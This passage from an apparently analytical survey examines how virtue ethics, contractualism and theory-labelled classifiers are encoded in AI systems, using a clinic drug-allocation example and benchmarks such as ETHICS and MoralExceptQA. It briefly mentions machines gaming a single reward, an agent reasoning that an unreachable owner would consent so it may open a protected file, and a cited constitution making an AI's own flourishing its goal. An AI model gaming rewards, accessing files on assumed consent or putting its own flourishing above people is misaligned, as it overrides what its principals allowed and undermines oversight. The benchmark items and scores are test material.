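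In the clinic, lowering the machine's trait score by 5 for dishonesty has the same effect on its computation as a deontologist's penalty of 5 for lying.

### Copying an exemplar

In the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory, people learn what "honesty" means from admirable people, much as they learn the word "water" without knowing any chemistry. Govindarajulu and colleagues write this theory in the formal logic that two of them had used for double effect. Their main definitions are:

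- **Admiration:** a learner admires another agent's past action if the learner is pleased and believes that the action had positive total utility.
- **Exemplar:** an agent whom the learner has admired at least n times.
- **Trait:** a kind of situation paired with a kind of action, where the agent has performed the action in at least m such situations.
- **Learning:** the learner adopts a trait it believes an exemplar has, and performs the action whenever the situation arises.

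A virtuous agent is one whom at least n others treat as an exemplar, and a virtue is a trait that at least n virtuous agents share. (The printed formula for a virtue omits the condition that the agents be virtuous, so read literally it makes any common habit a virtue.)

In their simulation, which runs in 3.6 seconds, a seller correctly describes one new item and one old one. The learner, which already counts the seller as an exemplar, generalises from the two cases and then describes a third item correctly. But the trait it learns is to say what it believes when it also believes that saying so has positive utility. This trait wouldn't require the clinic's machine to tell Ana a truth that did more harm than good.

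Admiration has the same weakness. KEEP raises total felt welfare by 6 and LIE by 11, compared with giving nobody the drug. A learner pleased by both would admire both, and could take a habitual liar as its exemplar. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the source of the utilities to later work. Their definitions also let the learner pick up habits unrelated to what it admired, so it will learn to hum if the honest seller always hums.

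Berberich and Diepold suggest inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes an exemplar, infers the reward that would best explain the exemplar's behaviour, and trains a machine on that reward. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a doctor always picks KEEP because of the promise to Ana. A reward that ignores promises and counts Ana's welfare twice also puts KEEP first, with 24 points to LIE's 23 and SPLIT's 22. A machine trained on that reward would still favour Ana if the doctor had promised the drug to Ben. Observing the doctor with other patients would help, provided the record includes who promised what to whom.

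The planning framework that restricts a car to actions its exemplar took in the same state avoids this inference, but it offers no guidance in states the exemplar never faced. Berberich and Diepold also expect a shortage of examples, because ancient biographies and religious texts describe too few situations, most of them unlike modern ones. They propose collecting new examples from the public, and they expect people to behave better than usual when they know they are being recorded. That would improve the data, although the machine might also be learning from people who wanted to look good.

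### Virtuous agents in a tragedy of the commons

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) describes agents with built-in traits that are adjusted by experience. In the simulated BridgeWorld, 100 agents live on a central island. Each day they cross a bridge to one of four other islands, only one of which has food, and each outward crossing carries a 10% chance of falling into the water. Agents can also starve.

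Agents can ask one another where the food is, beg for food, or call for rescue. Three numbers between −1 and +1, for honesty, generosity and courage, determine how an agent responds. It tells the truth about food it knows of if its honesty is above zero, and shares food if its generosity is above zero. It attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds the strength of the current, a random number on the same scale. Stronger currents make failure more likely, and if a rescue fails, both agents drown.

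After each response, the agent strengthens or weakens the relevant trait depending on whether the result served its aim. This aim stands in for eudaimonia, Aristotle's term for flourishing. Selfish agents aim at their own survival, others seek praise and avoid blame, and a third type combines selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents also copy the traits of more successful agents with the same aim. New agents replace agents that die, usually inheriting the average of two others' traits.

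The table shows average death rates from ten runs of 1,000 days. Stenseke calculates the rate as deaths per day divided by five.

| Aim | Without exemplars | Copying exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | not tested |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Copying exemplars made selfish populations much deadlier and had little effect on the others. An exemplar is an agent that has done better at the shared aim, so copying spreads whatever serves that aim. Agents that sought praise did only a little better than those that learned nothing. Stenseke attributes this partly to praise, which encouraged agents to attempt reckless rescues and give away too much food.

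Degree matters most for courage, since an agent with a generosity of 0.1 feeds a beggar just as one with a generosity of 1 does. If a rescue succeeds with probability p, an attempt leaves 2p agents alive on average, while refusing leaves one. An attempt therefore saves lives on average only if p is above one half, which is when the current is below zero. If all agents are equally brave and every strength of current is equally likely, the level of courage that minimises drownings is zero, halfway between cowardice and recklessness. This matches Aristotle's mean, but a utilitarian could reach the same value just by minimising deaths.

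### A pull towards a virtuous policy

Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, worry that people will see virtue learned from rewards as consequentialism. They want something besides the reward to motivate virtuous behaviour, and propose affinity-based reinforcement learning. The designer specifies how often a virtuous exemplar would choose each action, and the machine maximises

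expected reward − λ × divergence from the exemplar's probabilities

where the weight λ sets how strongly the exemplar pulls.

In *Exploring Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning for Designing Artificial Virtuous Agents in Stochastic Environments*, Vishwanath and Omlin (2024) tried this in a world based on the video game *Papers, Please*. The agent is an immigration officer who has a family to support and is sometimes offered bribes. According to *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025), the agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ rose, until it did so about as often as the exemplar.

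In the board game, Vishwanath and Omlin made the exemplar's probabilities depend on the situation. An option that moved a chosen trait towards its target got a probability of 0.6, and the other two got 0.2 each. When each player had one chosen trait, the players reached its target 98% to 99% of the time. Without the pull towards the exemplar's probabilities, they reached each trait target slightly more than half the time.

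The share of all goals the players reached also rose, from 39% to between 58% and 63%, but the rise probably has little to do with virtue, because pulls unrelated to virtue had similar effects. A pull towards choosing all three options equally often raised the share to 57%. A pull on both players towards the first option, whatever it contained, raised it to 68%, because matching choices increase satisfaction.

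Cooperation needed a much higher λ. When λ was raised from 5 to 1,000, players reached the satisfaction target 95% of the time, up from 8%, but their average reward fell from 29.7 to −8.0.

The clinic case shows what the weight does. Suppose an honest exemplar picks KEEP with probability 0.45, SPLIT with 0.50 and LIE with 0.05. The machine maximises total felt welfare minus λ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exemplar, a standard measure that averages the logarithm of the ratio between the machine's probabilities and the exemplar's. If q is the exemplar's probability for an option and U is the option's total welfare, the best policy gives that option a probability proportional to

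q × e^(U/λ)

LIE is then likelier than SPLIT if 0.05e^(20/λ) is greater than 0.50e^(16/λ), which means that λ is below 4/ln 10, or about 1.74.

| Weight λ | KEEP | SPLIT | LIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 3 | 32% | 49% | 19% |
| 10 | 41% | 51% | 8% |
| no limit | 45% | 50% | 5% |

When the weight is above 1.74, SPLIT is the most likely choice. KEEP is never the most likely choice, because both the exemplar and the welfare totals favour SPLIT over KEEP. At every finite weight, the machine lies more often than its exemplar.

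The weight sets how much welfare the machine will give up to resemble a good person, and virtue ethics doesn't say what it should be. Its effect depends on how the designer measures welfare and resemblance. If the designer doubles every welfare figure, the threshold doubles. Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues also describe a version that averages the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, which puts the threshold at about 13.3. The two measures differ even more when the exemplar never lies. The Kullback–Leibler measure then gives any chance of LIE an infinite penalty, which bans lying absolutely, while the squared measure still lets the machine lie if the gain is large enough.

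The exemplar's 5% lying rate raises another problem. A good doctor who occasionally lies presumably has a reason, such as sparing a patient with dementia who keeps asking for a dead spouse. A machine that copies only the overall rate will lie to patients when no such reason exists. Setting a separate probability for each situation would fix this, but the designer would then have to write the doctor's practical wisdom into the machine by hand. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that exemplars become harder to specify as problems grow more complex.

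### Whether a trait score is just another outcome

Ghasemi and Crowley argue that machines bound by rules written in advance struggle with ambiguous or changing situations, and that obeying rules doesn't give them lasting habits. They also argue that a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages machines to game it. They propose treating virtues as dispositions of the whole policy that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change. Machines would learn these dispositions by observing imperfect exemplars, with a separate reward for each virtue and a pull towards an exemplar that designers can revise. Researchers would test the dispositions by reversing the incentives or replacing the other agents. Ghasemi and Crowley also want designers to draw on other traditions, such as Daoism, whose preference for minimal intervention they would encode as a reward for reversible,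 low-impact actions.

Stenseke considers the objection that BridgeWorld turns virtue into one more outcome to maximise, and replies that although outcomes guide the learning, the agent's character produces its actions. This is a fair description of how the agents decide, but many utilitarians also recommend acting from good habits instead of calculating each time. The selfish agents acquired their traits by the same process, and Stenseke calls them virtuous only in the sense that they learn to maximise selfish behaviour. Whether a trait counts as a virtue in BridgeWorld therefore depends on the aim the designer chose.

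Ghasemi and Crowley propose giving each virtue its own reward, which keeps conflicts between virtues such as honesty and generosity visible. They recognise that separate rewards don't determine which policy the machine should use when no policy scores best on all of them.

The pull towards an exemplar answers the objection better, because it applies to what the machine is disposed to do. Suppose two machines both pick KEEP this morning, but one would have lied eight times out of ten. A reward for the act scores them equally, but the divergence penalty doesn't. Even so, a large enough gain in welfare will outweigh the penalty. If LIE brought Ben and Carla 4 more units of welfare between them, the threshold would double to about 3.5. With that gain, retraining the machine with a weight of 3 would change its likeliest choice from SPLIT to LIE. The designer could stop training to preserve the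 habit, but the machine would then stop learning from experience, which Aristotle thought practical wisdom required.

Motives are even harder to encode. The proposed tests can show that a machine stays generous when its partners change, but this doesn't establish its motive, since a vain person can be reliably generous too. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether their methods would reduce all ethical guidance to a single reward, and suggest that this may be a structural limitation of standard reinforcement learning.

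Some developers describe a chatbot's character in words, so they don't have to start with a number, but they still have to decide whose flourishing the virtues serve. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a constitution based on Aristotle in which the goal is the AI's own flourishing, and helping people is commendable only insofar as it exercises the AI's virtues.

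## Encoding contractualism as agreement or as the strongest complaint

In the clinic case, a contractualist wants a decision that Ana, Ben and Carla could each accept, so the machine has to represent all three people's objections and work out which prevails. The calculation depends on which philosopher's question the machine is built to answer. John Rawls asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), asked what self-interested people would agree to if each could walk away from the bargain.

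### Choosing from behind a veil

One way to encode the veil is to imagine a single chooser who will become one of the three patients but doesn't know which. This makes the chooser impartial, but the machine still needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. If the chooser treats each identity as equally likely and maximises expected welfare, as Harsanyi proposed, the option with the highest average wins, so the machine lies. If the chooser uses maximin, as Rawls proposed, the machine picks SPLIT.

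Harsanyi attacked maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) with a choice between two jobs. One is tedious and badly paid but in New York, where you live. The other is interesting and well paid but in Chicago, and to take it you must catch a plane that has a tiny chance of crashing. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so someone who follows it stays in New York. Rawls thought maximin suited only the special conditions behind the veil, where people have no basis for estimating probabilities. That condition no longer holds when a programmer lists three patients and assigns each a probability of one in three.

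Rawls also intended people behind the veil to choose principles for a society's basic institutions. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes the two principles he thought they would choose. One guarantees everyone equal basic liberties. The other allows social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities most benefit the least advantaged. A machine that applies maximin to three welfare scores keeps only the requirement about benefiting the least advantaged.

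### A Rawlsian algorithm for car crashes

The philosopher Derek Leben applied Rawls's reasoning to single decisions in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then takes the action that a self-interested person would agree to from a fair starting position. Leben assumes that such a person would use maximin.

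*How to Build a Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) considers a car with one passenger that can either brake and still hit four pedestrians, or swerve into a wall. Braking leaves each pedestrian a 5% chance of survival, and swerving leaves the passenger a 1% chance. Anyone the car spares has a 99% chance. The algorithm maximizes the lowest survival chance, which is 5% if the car brakes and 1% if it swerves, so the car brakes. On average, 1.19 of the five people then survive, compared with 3.97 if it had swerved. The car would still brake if there were 400 pedestrians, but it would swerve if the 5% and the 1% were swapped.

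Leben's algorithm breaks ties much as leximin does, by "masking" the lowest figures, and chooses at random if a tie remains. A programmer has to decide what masking removes. Suppose both kinds of crash leave a 5% chance of survival. If masking removes one figure at a time, braking still has three 5% figures left and swerving has none, so the car swerves and spares the four pedestrians. If masking removes every 5% figure at once, only 99% figures remain, so the car chooses at random between endangering one person and endangering four.

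A self-interested person behind the veil probably wouldn't agree to this algorithm. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people has a 24% chance of surviving if the car brakes and 79% if it swerves. The algorithm would even choose a 1.1% chance of survival for all five over a 1% chance for one and 99% for the other four. Rawls defended maximin on the ground that it secures a minimum people can count on, which a 5% chance of survival doesn't provide. If the chooser compares final outcomes instead of chances of survival, the worst outcome is death under either action, so maximin can't rank one action above the other.

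Leben replies that the result will seem less strange to someone who takes the veil of ignorance seriously, and that any moral rule gives some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. Another objection is that the algorithm gives people a reason not to take precautions, because it protects whoever is most likely to die. Leben thinks this incentive is weak, because such dilemmas are rare and precautions help in every other kind of accident.

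Engineers can also give the worst-off person some priority without making it absolute. IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a route planner, built by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, that weighs risks across thousands of possible manoeuvres. Its five principles include protecting whoever a collision might affect worst and reducing overall risk.

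### What people choose when they don't know their position

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) used an AI assistant to test Rawls's and Harsanyi's different predictions about choices behind the veil. Its five studies recruited 2,508 people online. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, where some positions had far more trees than others, and chose whether the assistant would help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those who already had the most. Some participants chose before learning their own position, and others chose afterwards.

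In four of the studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. In the first study, with 239 people, the veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 9.3. In two later studies, with about 890 people each, the figures were 2.6 and 2.2, which are probably better estimates. In the fifth study, the researchers charted each principle's results but labelled the principles only "A" and "B", and they found no significant effect. The wording may therefore matter a good deal, since "Collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged" is an appealing description of maximin.

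The researchers then gave people a new position and asked them to choose again. Among those who had originally chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose a bonus by doing so, 66% of the veil group in the second study made the same choice again, compared with 30% of the others. However, nobody played this extra round, so no one actually gave up a bonus by sticking to the principle.

These results support Rawls's conclusion better than they support his argument for it. He imagined self-interested people behind the veil, who choose maximin to protect themselves. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51%. People gave those explanations after choosing, so some may have been rationalising. But if fairness did drive the choices, the veil worked by reminding people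 of a moral value they already held. Participants had only two principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues note that in other experiments people have favoured hybrids, such as maximising the total above a guaranteed minimum.

### The strongest complaint

Maximin depends on how badly off people are, but not on how much better off they could have been. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, thinks this difference matters morally and that Rawls and the utilitarians both overlook it. Scanlon's theory can take it into account. Voorhoeve, in *Should Losses Count?*, examines an interpretation of that theory called the Complaint Model, in which a person's complaint against an option grows with how badly off they are and how much they lose compared with the option that is best for them. In this model, someone can reasonably reject an option if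 their complaint against it is larger than anyone's complaint against any alternative.

In Voorhoeve's example, a town council can either improve a park for Bob or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the sea. Improving the park leaves Ann at 49 and Bob at 52. Removing the wall leaves Ann at 79 and Bob at 48. Maximin selects the park because its lowest score is 49, compared with 48 for removing the wall. But Ann loses 30 if the council improves the park, while Bob loses only 4 if it removes the wall, so the Complaint Model can select removing the wall.

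In the clinic, Ana does best under KEEP and the other two under LIE. The simplest encoding measures each complaint by this shortfall alone:

| Option | Ana's complaint | Ben's complaint | Carla's complaint | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| SPLIT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| LIE | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

SPLIT wins because its largest complaint is smaller than that of any other option. To give extra weight to people who are badly off, Voorhoeve takes the square root of each welfare score before subtracting. SPLIT still wins, with a largest complaint of 0.76 against 1.27 for each of the other options.

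The machine's choice depends on which options it considers. If KEEP and SPLIT are the only options, Ben and Carla lose 2 each under KEEP and Ana loses 3 under SPLIT, so it chooses KEEP. If SPLIT and LIE are the only options, Carla loses 4 under SPLIT and Ana loses 3 under LIE, so it chooses LIE. When all three options are available, it chooses SPLIT. No fixed score for each option can reproduce these choices, so a machine trained on a reward would need the list of available options as part of the state.

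This is a problem for a designer who combines complaints with a ban on lying. The machine chooses KEEP if a filter removes LIE before the machine calculates complaints, but SPLIT if the filter removes it afterwards, because Carla's complaint against KEEP then still includes what she would have gained from the deception. Most people would probably say she can't complain about missing out on the proceeds of a lie. But a designer who leaves out that part of her complaint has already assumed that the lie is wrong, which the theory was supposed to establish.

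Voorhoeve rejects the Complaint Model because of another case. On a circular island, 900 people, numbered in order along the coast, have a disease that gets steadily worse until they are treated. A doctor can take one of two roads. On the first, the doctor reaches person 1 on day 1, person 2 on day 2, and so on, up to person 900 on day 900. On the second, the doctor reaches person 900 on day 2, person 1 on day 3, and so on, up to person 899 on day 901. Person 900 waits 898 days longer if the doctor takes the first road, and everyone else waits 2 days longer if the doctor takes the second. The Complaint Model therefore selects the second road. Yet when the waits on each road are ranked from shortest to longest, each is a day longer on the second road.

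Adding up the complaints would select the first road, but it would also remove what is distinctive about the model. Each person's complaint is their best possible score minus their actual score. The best possible scores are the same whatever the machine does, so minimising the total of the complaints is the same as maximising the total of the actual scores. In the clinic, the complaints total 11, 10 and 6, so the machine chooses the option with the lowest total, which is to lie.

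### What the complaint score leaves out

Scanlon's test applies to principles for the general regulation of behaviour, whereas the clinic's table compares three acts. A principle that let clinics break promises whenever that raised total welfare would affect everyone who plans around a clinic's promises, not just this clinic's patients. To score principles, the machine would have to predict how people would fare under each one, rather than the result of a single decision. Voorhoeve also sets aside entitlements and special claims, so the Complaint Model in this form isn't designed for a case that involves a promise.

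"Reasonably" is itself a moral term. A burglar loses a great deal under a principle that forbids burglary, but that loss isn't a reasonable ground for rejecting the principle. A formula that counts only lost welfare can't distinguish the burglar's complaint from the householder's.

In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) try to preserve more of Scanlon's theory by encoding reasons as arguments. They list three conditions that Scanlon places on an objection. It must be personal, concerning the objector's own interests; individual, so nobody can object on behalf of total welfare; and generic, so anyone in the same position could raise it.

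In their example, a household assistant that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette is talking to that person's partner. The smoker has an argument from privacy against telling the partner, with a weight of 3. The partner has an argument from autonomy for being told, with a weight of 2, since knowing would allow better-informed choices. Rules determine who may use which argument. For instance, only someone who owns the information and isn't receiving it can object on grounds of privacy, and the smoker's consent would cancel the objection. The privacy argument is stronger, so the assistant doesn't tell the partner. The number of arguments makes no difference, so the smoker's argument would still defeat the others if five relatives each had an autonomy argument with a weight of 2.

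The verdict now depends largely on the weights. If the partner's weight were 3, the two arguments would defeat each other and the assistant would have no verdict. If it were 4, the assistant would tell. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could exaggerate their weights to win, and that the link between a weight and what someone can reasonably reject is still informal. Personal weights also fit poorly with the requirement that reasons be generic, because an unusually secretive person gets a stronger objection than anyone else in the same position.

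### Where the bargaining starts

In Gauthier's theory, people agree to whatever leaves them better off than no agreement would, so the encoding doesn't require a judgment about which complaints are reasonable. The stronger someone's position without a deal, the more they can demand. The encoding must therefore include a fallback point, the welfare each person gets if talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution picks the option with the highest product of everyone's gains over that point.

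| Fallback for Ana, Ben and Carla | KEEP | SPLIT | LIE | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 81 | 150 | 216 | LIE |
| 2, 2, 0 | 21 | 60 | 54 | SPLIT |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 | SPLIT |
| 9, 3, 3 | no change | Ana refuses | Ana refuses | KEEP |

The fallback of 3 each assumes that nobody gets the drug without an agreement. KEEP then gives Ben and Carla nothing, LIE gives Ana nothing, and only SPLIT benefits all three. If the promise stands until Ana gives it up, the fallback is KEEP, and any change would leave her worse off. The fallback of 2, 2 and 0 might apply if all three would get worse without the clinic, Carla most of all.

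Gauthier's own rule instead divides each person's shortfall by the most they could have gained over the fallback, then minimises the largest result. SPLIT wins under this rule with any of the first three fallbacks, so the choice of rule can matter as well as the choice of fallback. Gauthier also held that people may not bargain with advantages they gained by making others worse off. This stops a bully from improving their fallback with threats, but the designer needs a theory of which advantages are legitimate before bargaining can begin.

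Bargainers can also agree on a lottery. If each has a fallback of 3, the lottery with the highest Nash product chooses LIE with probability two thirds and KEEP with probability one third. Its product is 26.7, more than twice SPLIT's. Ana would agree in advance to terms under which the machine will probably deceive her, and once she knew those terms, the deception would probably fail.

### Predicting when people will excuse a broken rule

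Some researchers use contractualism to predict people's moral judgments. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduces MoralExceptQA, a test built from 148 short stories in which someone might break a rule. The rules forbid cutting in line, interfering with other people's property, and cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. The stories vary in whether the act defeats the rule's purpose, and in who benefits or suffers and by how much. For example, 88% of people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip the line, but only 5% would make an exception for a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours.

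Jin and colleagues asked a language model, InstructGPT, about the rule's purpose and about the costs and benefits of breaking it before asking for a verdict. This raised its F1 score, a measure that balances performance on both kinds of answer, from 54 to 64 out of 100. Random guessing scored 49. Accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%, and always refusing the exception would have scored 61%. The extra questions mainly made the model less rigid. Without them, nearly all of its errors came from sticking to a rule that people would have relaxed. The researchers also found that its explanations overlooked 39% of the affected parties, a serious fault in a system meant to represent everyone's objections. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

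MoralExceptQA labels an exception permissible if most of the people surveyed approve of it, so a model could score perfectly by predicting majority opinion. Scanlon's theory, however, gives no special standing to a majority, and one person with a strong enough objection can defeat a principle that everyone else likes.

### Simulating a bargain

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from the fact that a machine can rarely assemble everyone its decision affects. They propose that it approximate the agreement those people would reach, and spend more effort when the stakes are high or the situation is unusual. The most expensive method is to have people actually negotiate. A cheaper one is to simulate the negotiation, and the cheapest is to follow a rule that stands in for past agreements. They suggest choosing the method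 with the highest expected value of

product of everyone's gains − cost of the method

Subtracting a penalty from the Nash product makes the units of each person's welfare matter again, a problem the Nash product alone avoids. Suppose a simulated negotiation would find SPLIT, with a product of 12, while the rule "keep promises" leads to KEEP, with a product of 0. The simulation carries a penalty of 5 and the rule carries none, so the machine runs the simulation, which scores 7 against the rule's 0. If the designer divides Ana's scale by ten, SPLIT's product falls to 1.2, the simulation scores −3.8, and the machine follows the rule instead.

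Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 240 stories about AI agents. In one, an agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it can't contact. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a rule does little harm and benefits everyone. In the 120 easy cases, it does more harm and benefits only the rule-breaker. When prompted to apply rules, the models did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they were almost always right but produced the most text. When allowed to choose a method, they fell between these two in accuracy and amount of text.

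The near-perfect score is weak evidence that the models can work out what people would agree to. The researchers themselves labelled the cases by mutual benefit, which the negotiation prompt also told the models to look for. Breaking the rule was the right answer in every hard case and the wrong one in every easy case, so the test hardly covers cases where people's interests are closely balanced.

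Later studies suggest that models can reason in this way but rarely do so unprompted. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 621 cases in which a model stayed with one ethical theory throughout its reasoning, and the theory was never contractarianism, the family that includes Gauthier's view. All three models tested could use it when told to. *MoReBench* (2025) asked models to reason within a named theory and scored them against criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. The models averaged 57 out of 100 on Gauthier's theory, compared with 66 on Kant's and 65 on Bentham's utilitarianism. Scores on Scanlon's theory ranged from 41 to 72.

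### Whether simulated agreement counts as agreement

The collaborator in the file story never agreed to anything. Levine and colleagues suggest that in their hard cases an agent may reason that the owner would consent, and so waive their property rights. But a person who would have consented has not actually waived a right. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

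This objection is weaker against Scanlon. On his view, an act is permissible because the agent can justify it to others, and someone's unreasonable refusal doesn't make it wrong. A simulation can therefore help a machine find the relevant reasons even though nobody has actually agreed to anything. But the simulation has to get those reasons right, and a model that predicts what people typically accept may only reproduce the concessions that weaker parties are used to making.

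If consent matters in itself, the formula that Levine and colleagues propose gives it too little weight. Asking people is one of the available methods, but their answers count only as information about their gains. Suppose the clinic's machine assigns a 99% probability to Ana agreeing to SPLIT. If the small chance of being wrong matters less than the burden of interrupting her, the machine won't ask. A designer who thinks the promise gives Ana a real say would need a filter that forbids SPLIT unless the machine asks her and she releases it from the promise.

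## Training classifiers on judgments labelled by theory

Designers who don't want to set a penalty, a baseline or a fallback point by hand can collect examples, have people label them, and train a model to predict the labels. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) did this theory by theory in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, which introduced the ETHICS dataset. Its more than 130,000 examples are divided among utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, justice and commonsense morality, with no category for contractualism.

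Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote and labelled most of the examples. They were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain who had passed a qualification test. Other workers then relabelled the examples, and the researchers discarded scenarios with too much disagreement. The main exception is a set of about 11,000 longer commonsense cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of them agreed.

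| Category | What people judged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | which scene is more pleasant for the person in it | eating a sour apple, or eating a sour laundry pod |
| Deontology (requests) | whether an excuse for refusing is reasonable | not walking a dog because the neighbours don't walk theirs |
| Deontology (roles) | whether a duty follows from a role | a teacher should give students feedback |
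| Virtue ethics | whether a trait fits a character | "polite", for a man who holds a lift door open |
| Justice (impartiality) | whether a reason justifies treating someone differently from usual | nagging a son because he failed an exam |
| Justice (desert) | whether a claim to deserve something is reasonable | avoiding jail because the theft was only a candy bar |
| Commonsense | whether the narrator clearly did wrong | taking cash from a wallet in the street |

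A claim about what someone deserves counts as "reasonable" here if an impartial observer could see why an ordinary person would make it. This standard is weaker than requiring the claim to be just.

### Learning a utility from pairs

For utilitarianism, the model reads one scene at a time and gives it a score U. If people ranked scene s₁ above scene s₂, training minimises

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

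The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the better scene scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. As with any reward learned from comparisons, a score of zero has no special meaning.

The gap between two scenes' scores reflects how predictable people's rankings are, not how much better one scene is. If 95% of the labels for a certain kind of pair favour the same scene, the loss is lowest when that scene scores about 2.9 higher, whether it is slightly nicer or incomparably better. A designer therefore has no good reason to add the scores up across people.

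In the clinic case, a scorer that ranked every scene correctly would put KEEP first for Ana and LIE first for Ben and Carla. If KEEP gave Ana 15 instead of 9, nobody's ranking would change, but KEEP's total would rise from 15 to 21 and overtake LIE's 20. Rankings made for one person at a time therefore cannot determine which total is right.

### Scores from 2020 to the present

The other theories use yes-or-no labels, and the examples come in groups. For justice and deontology, a model gets credit only if it classifies every example in a group correctly. With four examples in a group, random guessing succeeds (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time. This scoring rule makes scores look low. A model that is right on 90% of single examples would get about 66% of groups right if its errors were independent.

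In 2020 the best model was ALBERT-xxlarge, trained on ETHICS. GPT-3, given only a few dozen examples in its prompt, got 9.5% of the deontology groups right in the harder test set, barely more than chance. The researchers had built that set from the examples on which two small models performed worst. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) tested GPT-4 on samples of 50 or 100 from the same set.

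| Category | Chance | ALBERT-xxlarge (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3% | 38.2% | 86% |
| Deontology | 6.3% | 37.2% | 76% |
| Virtue ethics | 8.2% | 37.8% | 88% |
| Utilitarianism | 50% | 67.4% | 88% |
| Commonsense | 50% | 59.0% | 86% |

Two of GPT-4's tasks were easier than the originals. For virtue, it picked one trait from a list of five, which raises the accuracy of random guessing to 20%. For utilitarianism, it compared the two scenes directly instead of scoring each alone. Rodionov and colleagues also had to assume that GPT-4 had not seen the dataset in training. Some of GPT-4's errors look defensible. For example, its answer was marked wrong when it rejected one bug as enough reason to deserve a new hotel room.

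Newer results mostly count single examples, so they aren't comparable with the table. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored between 89% and 96% on ETHICS, depending on the prompt. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. It reports English F1 scores of 0.93 for commonsense, 0.92 for virtue, 0.87 for utilitarianism, and 0.77 for both deontology and justice. An accuracy of 77% on single examples would mean only about 35% on groups of four. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than all of these and presumably score higher, so ETHICS can no longer distinguish well between them.

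### Whether the labels belong to the theories

High scores show that models can predict these labels, but not that the labels have much to do with the theories. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) raises this doubt in its title.

The utilitarian labels concern one person. In the qualification test, workers must rank scenes in which a mother checks on her teenage son by how pleasant they are for the mother, not the son. The labels therefore supply one ingredient of utilitarianism, a view of what is good for someone, but not the sum over people that a utilitarian would ask for. That view is itself mixed, because the researchers told workers that "pleasant" also covers finishing a novel or helping a friend, which an objective list theorist might value apart from any pleasure.

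The pairs also lack numerical contrasts, such as $10 in one scene and $100 in the other, which workers had to avoid because comparing quantities is too easy. This makes the pairs a better test of language understanding but a worse test of utilitarianism, which depends on how many people benefit and by how much. One model trained on them scored saving 1,000 lives at 8.8 and saving a million at 9.3. It also scored "Everyone on Earth died" above a severe car accident. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the same model scored pulling a lever that saves three people and kills one above not pulling it, in keeping with utilitarianism. Because the model handles numbers so poorly, that result may not depend on how many people are saved. Swapping the three and the one would be an easy way to check.

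Later researchers have sometimes taken the category's name literally. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2024) describes it as maximising well-being "for all individuals involved". Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, found that four open models did worst on utilitarianism, and attributed this to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences across people. Yet the pair they print only requires ranking two versions of an afternoon by how good each is for the narrator, who plays hide-and-seek with a younger brother. In one the brother giggles, and in the other he gets tired enough to nap without whining.

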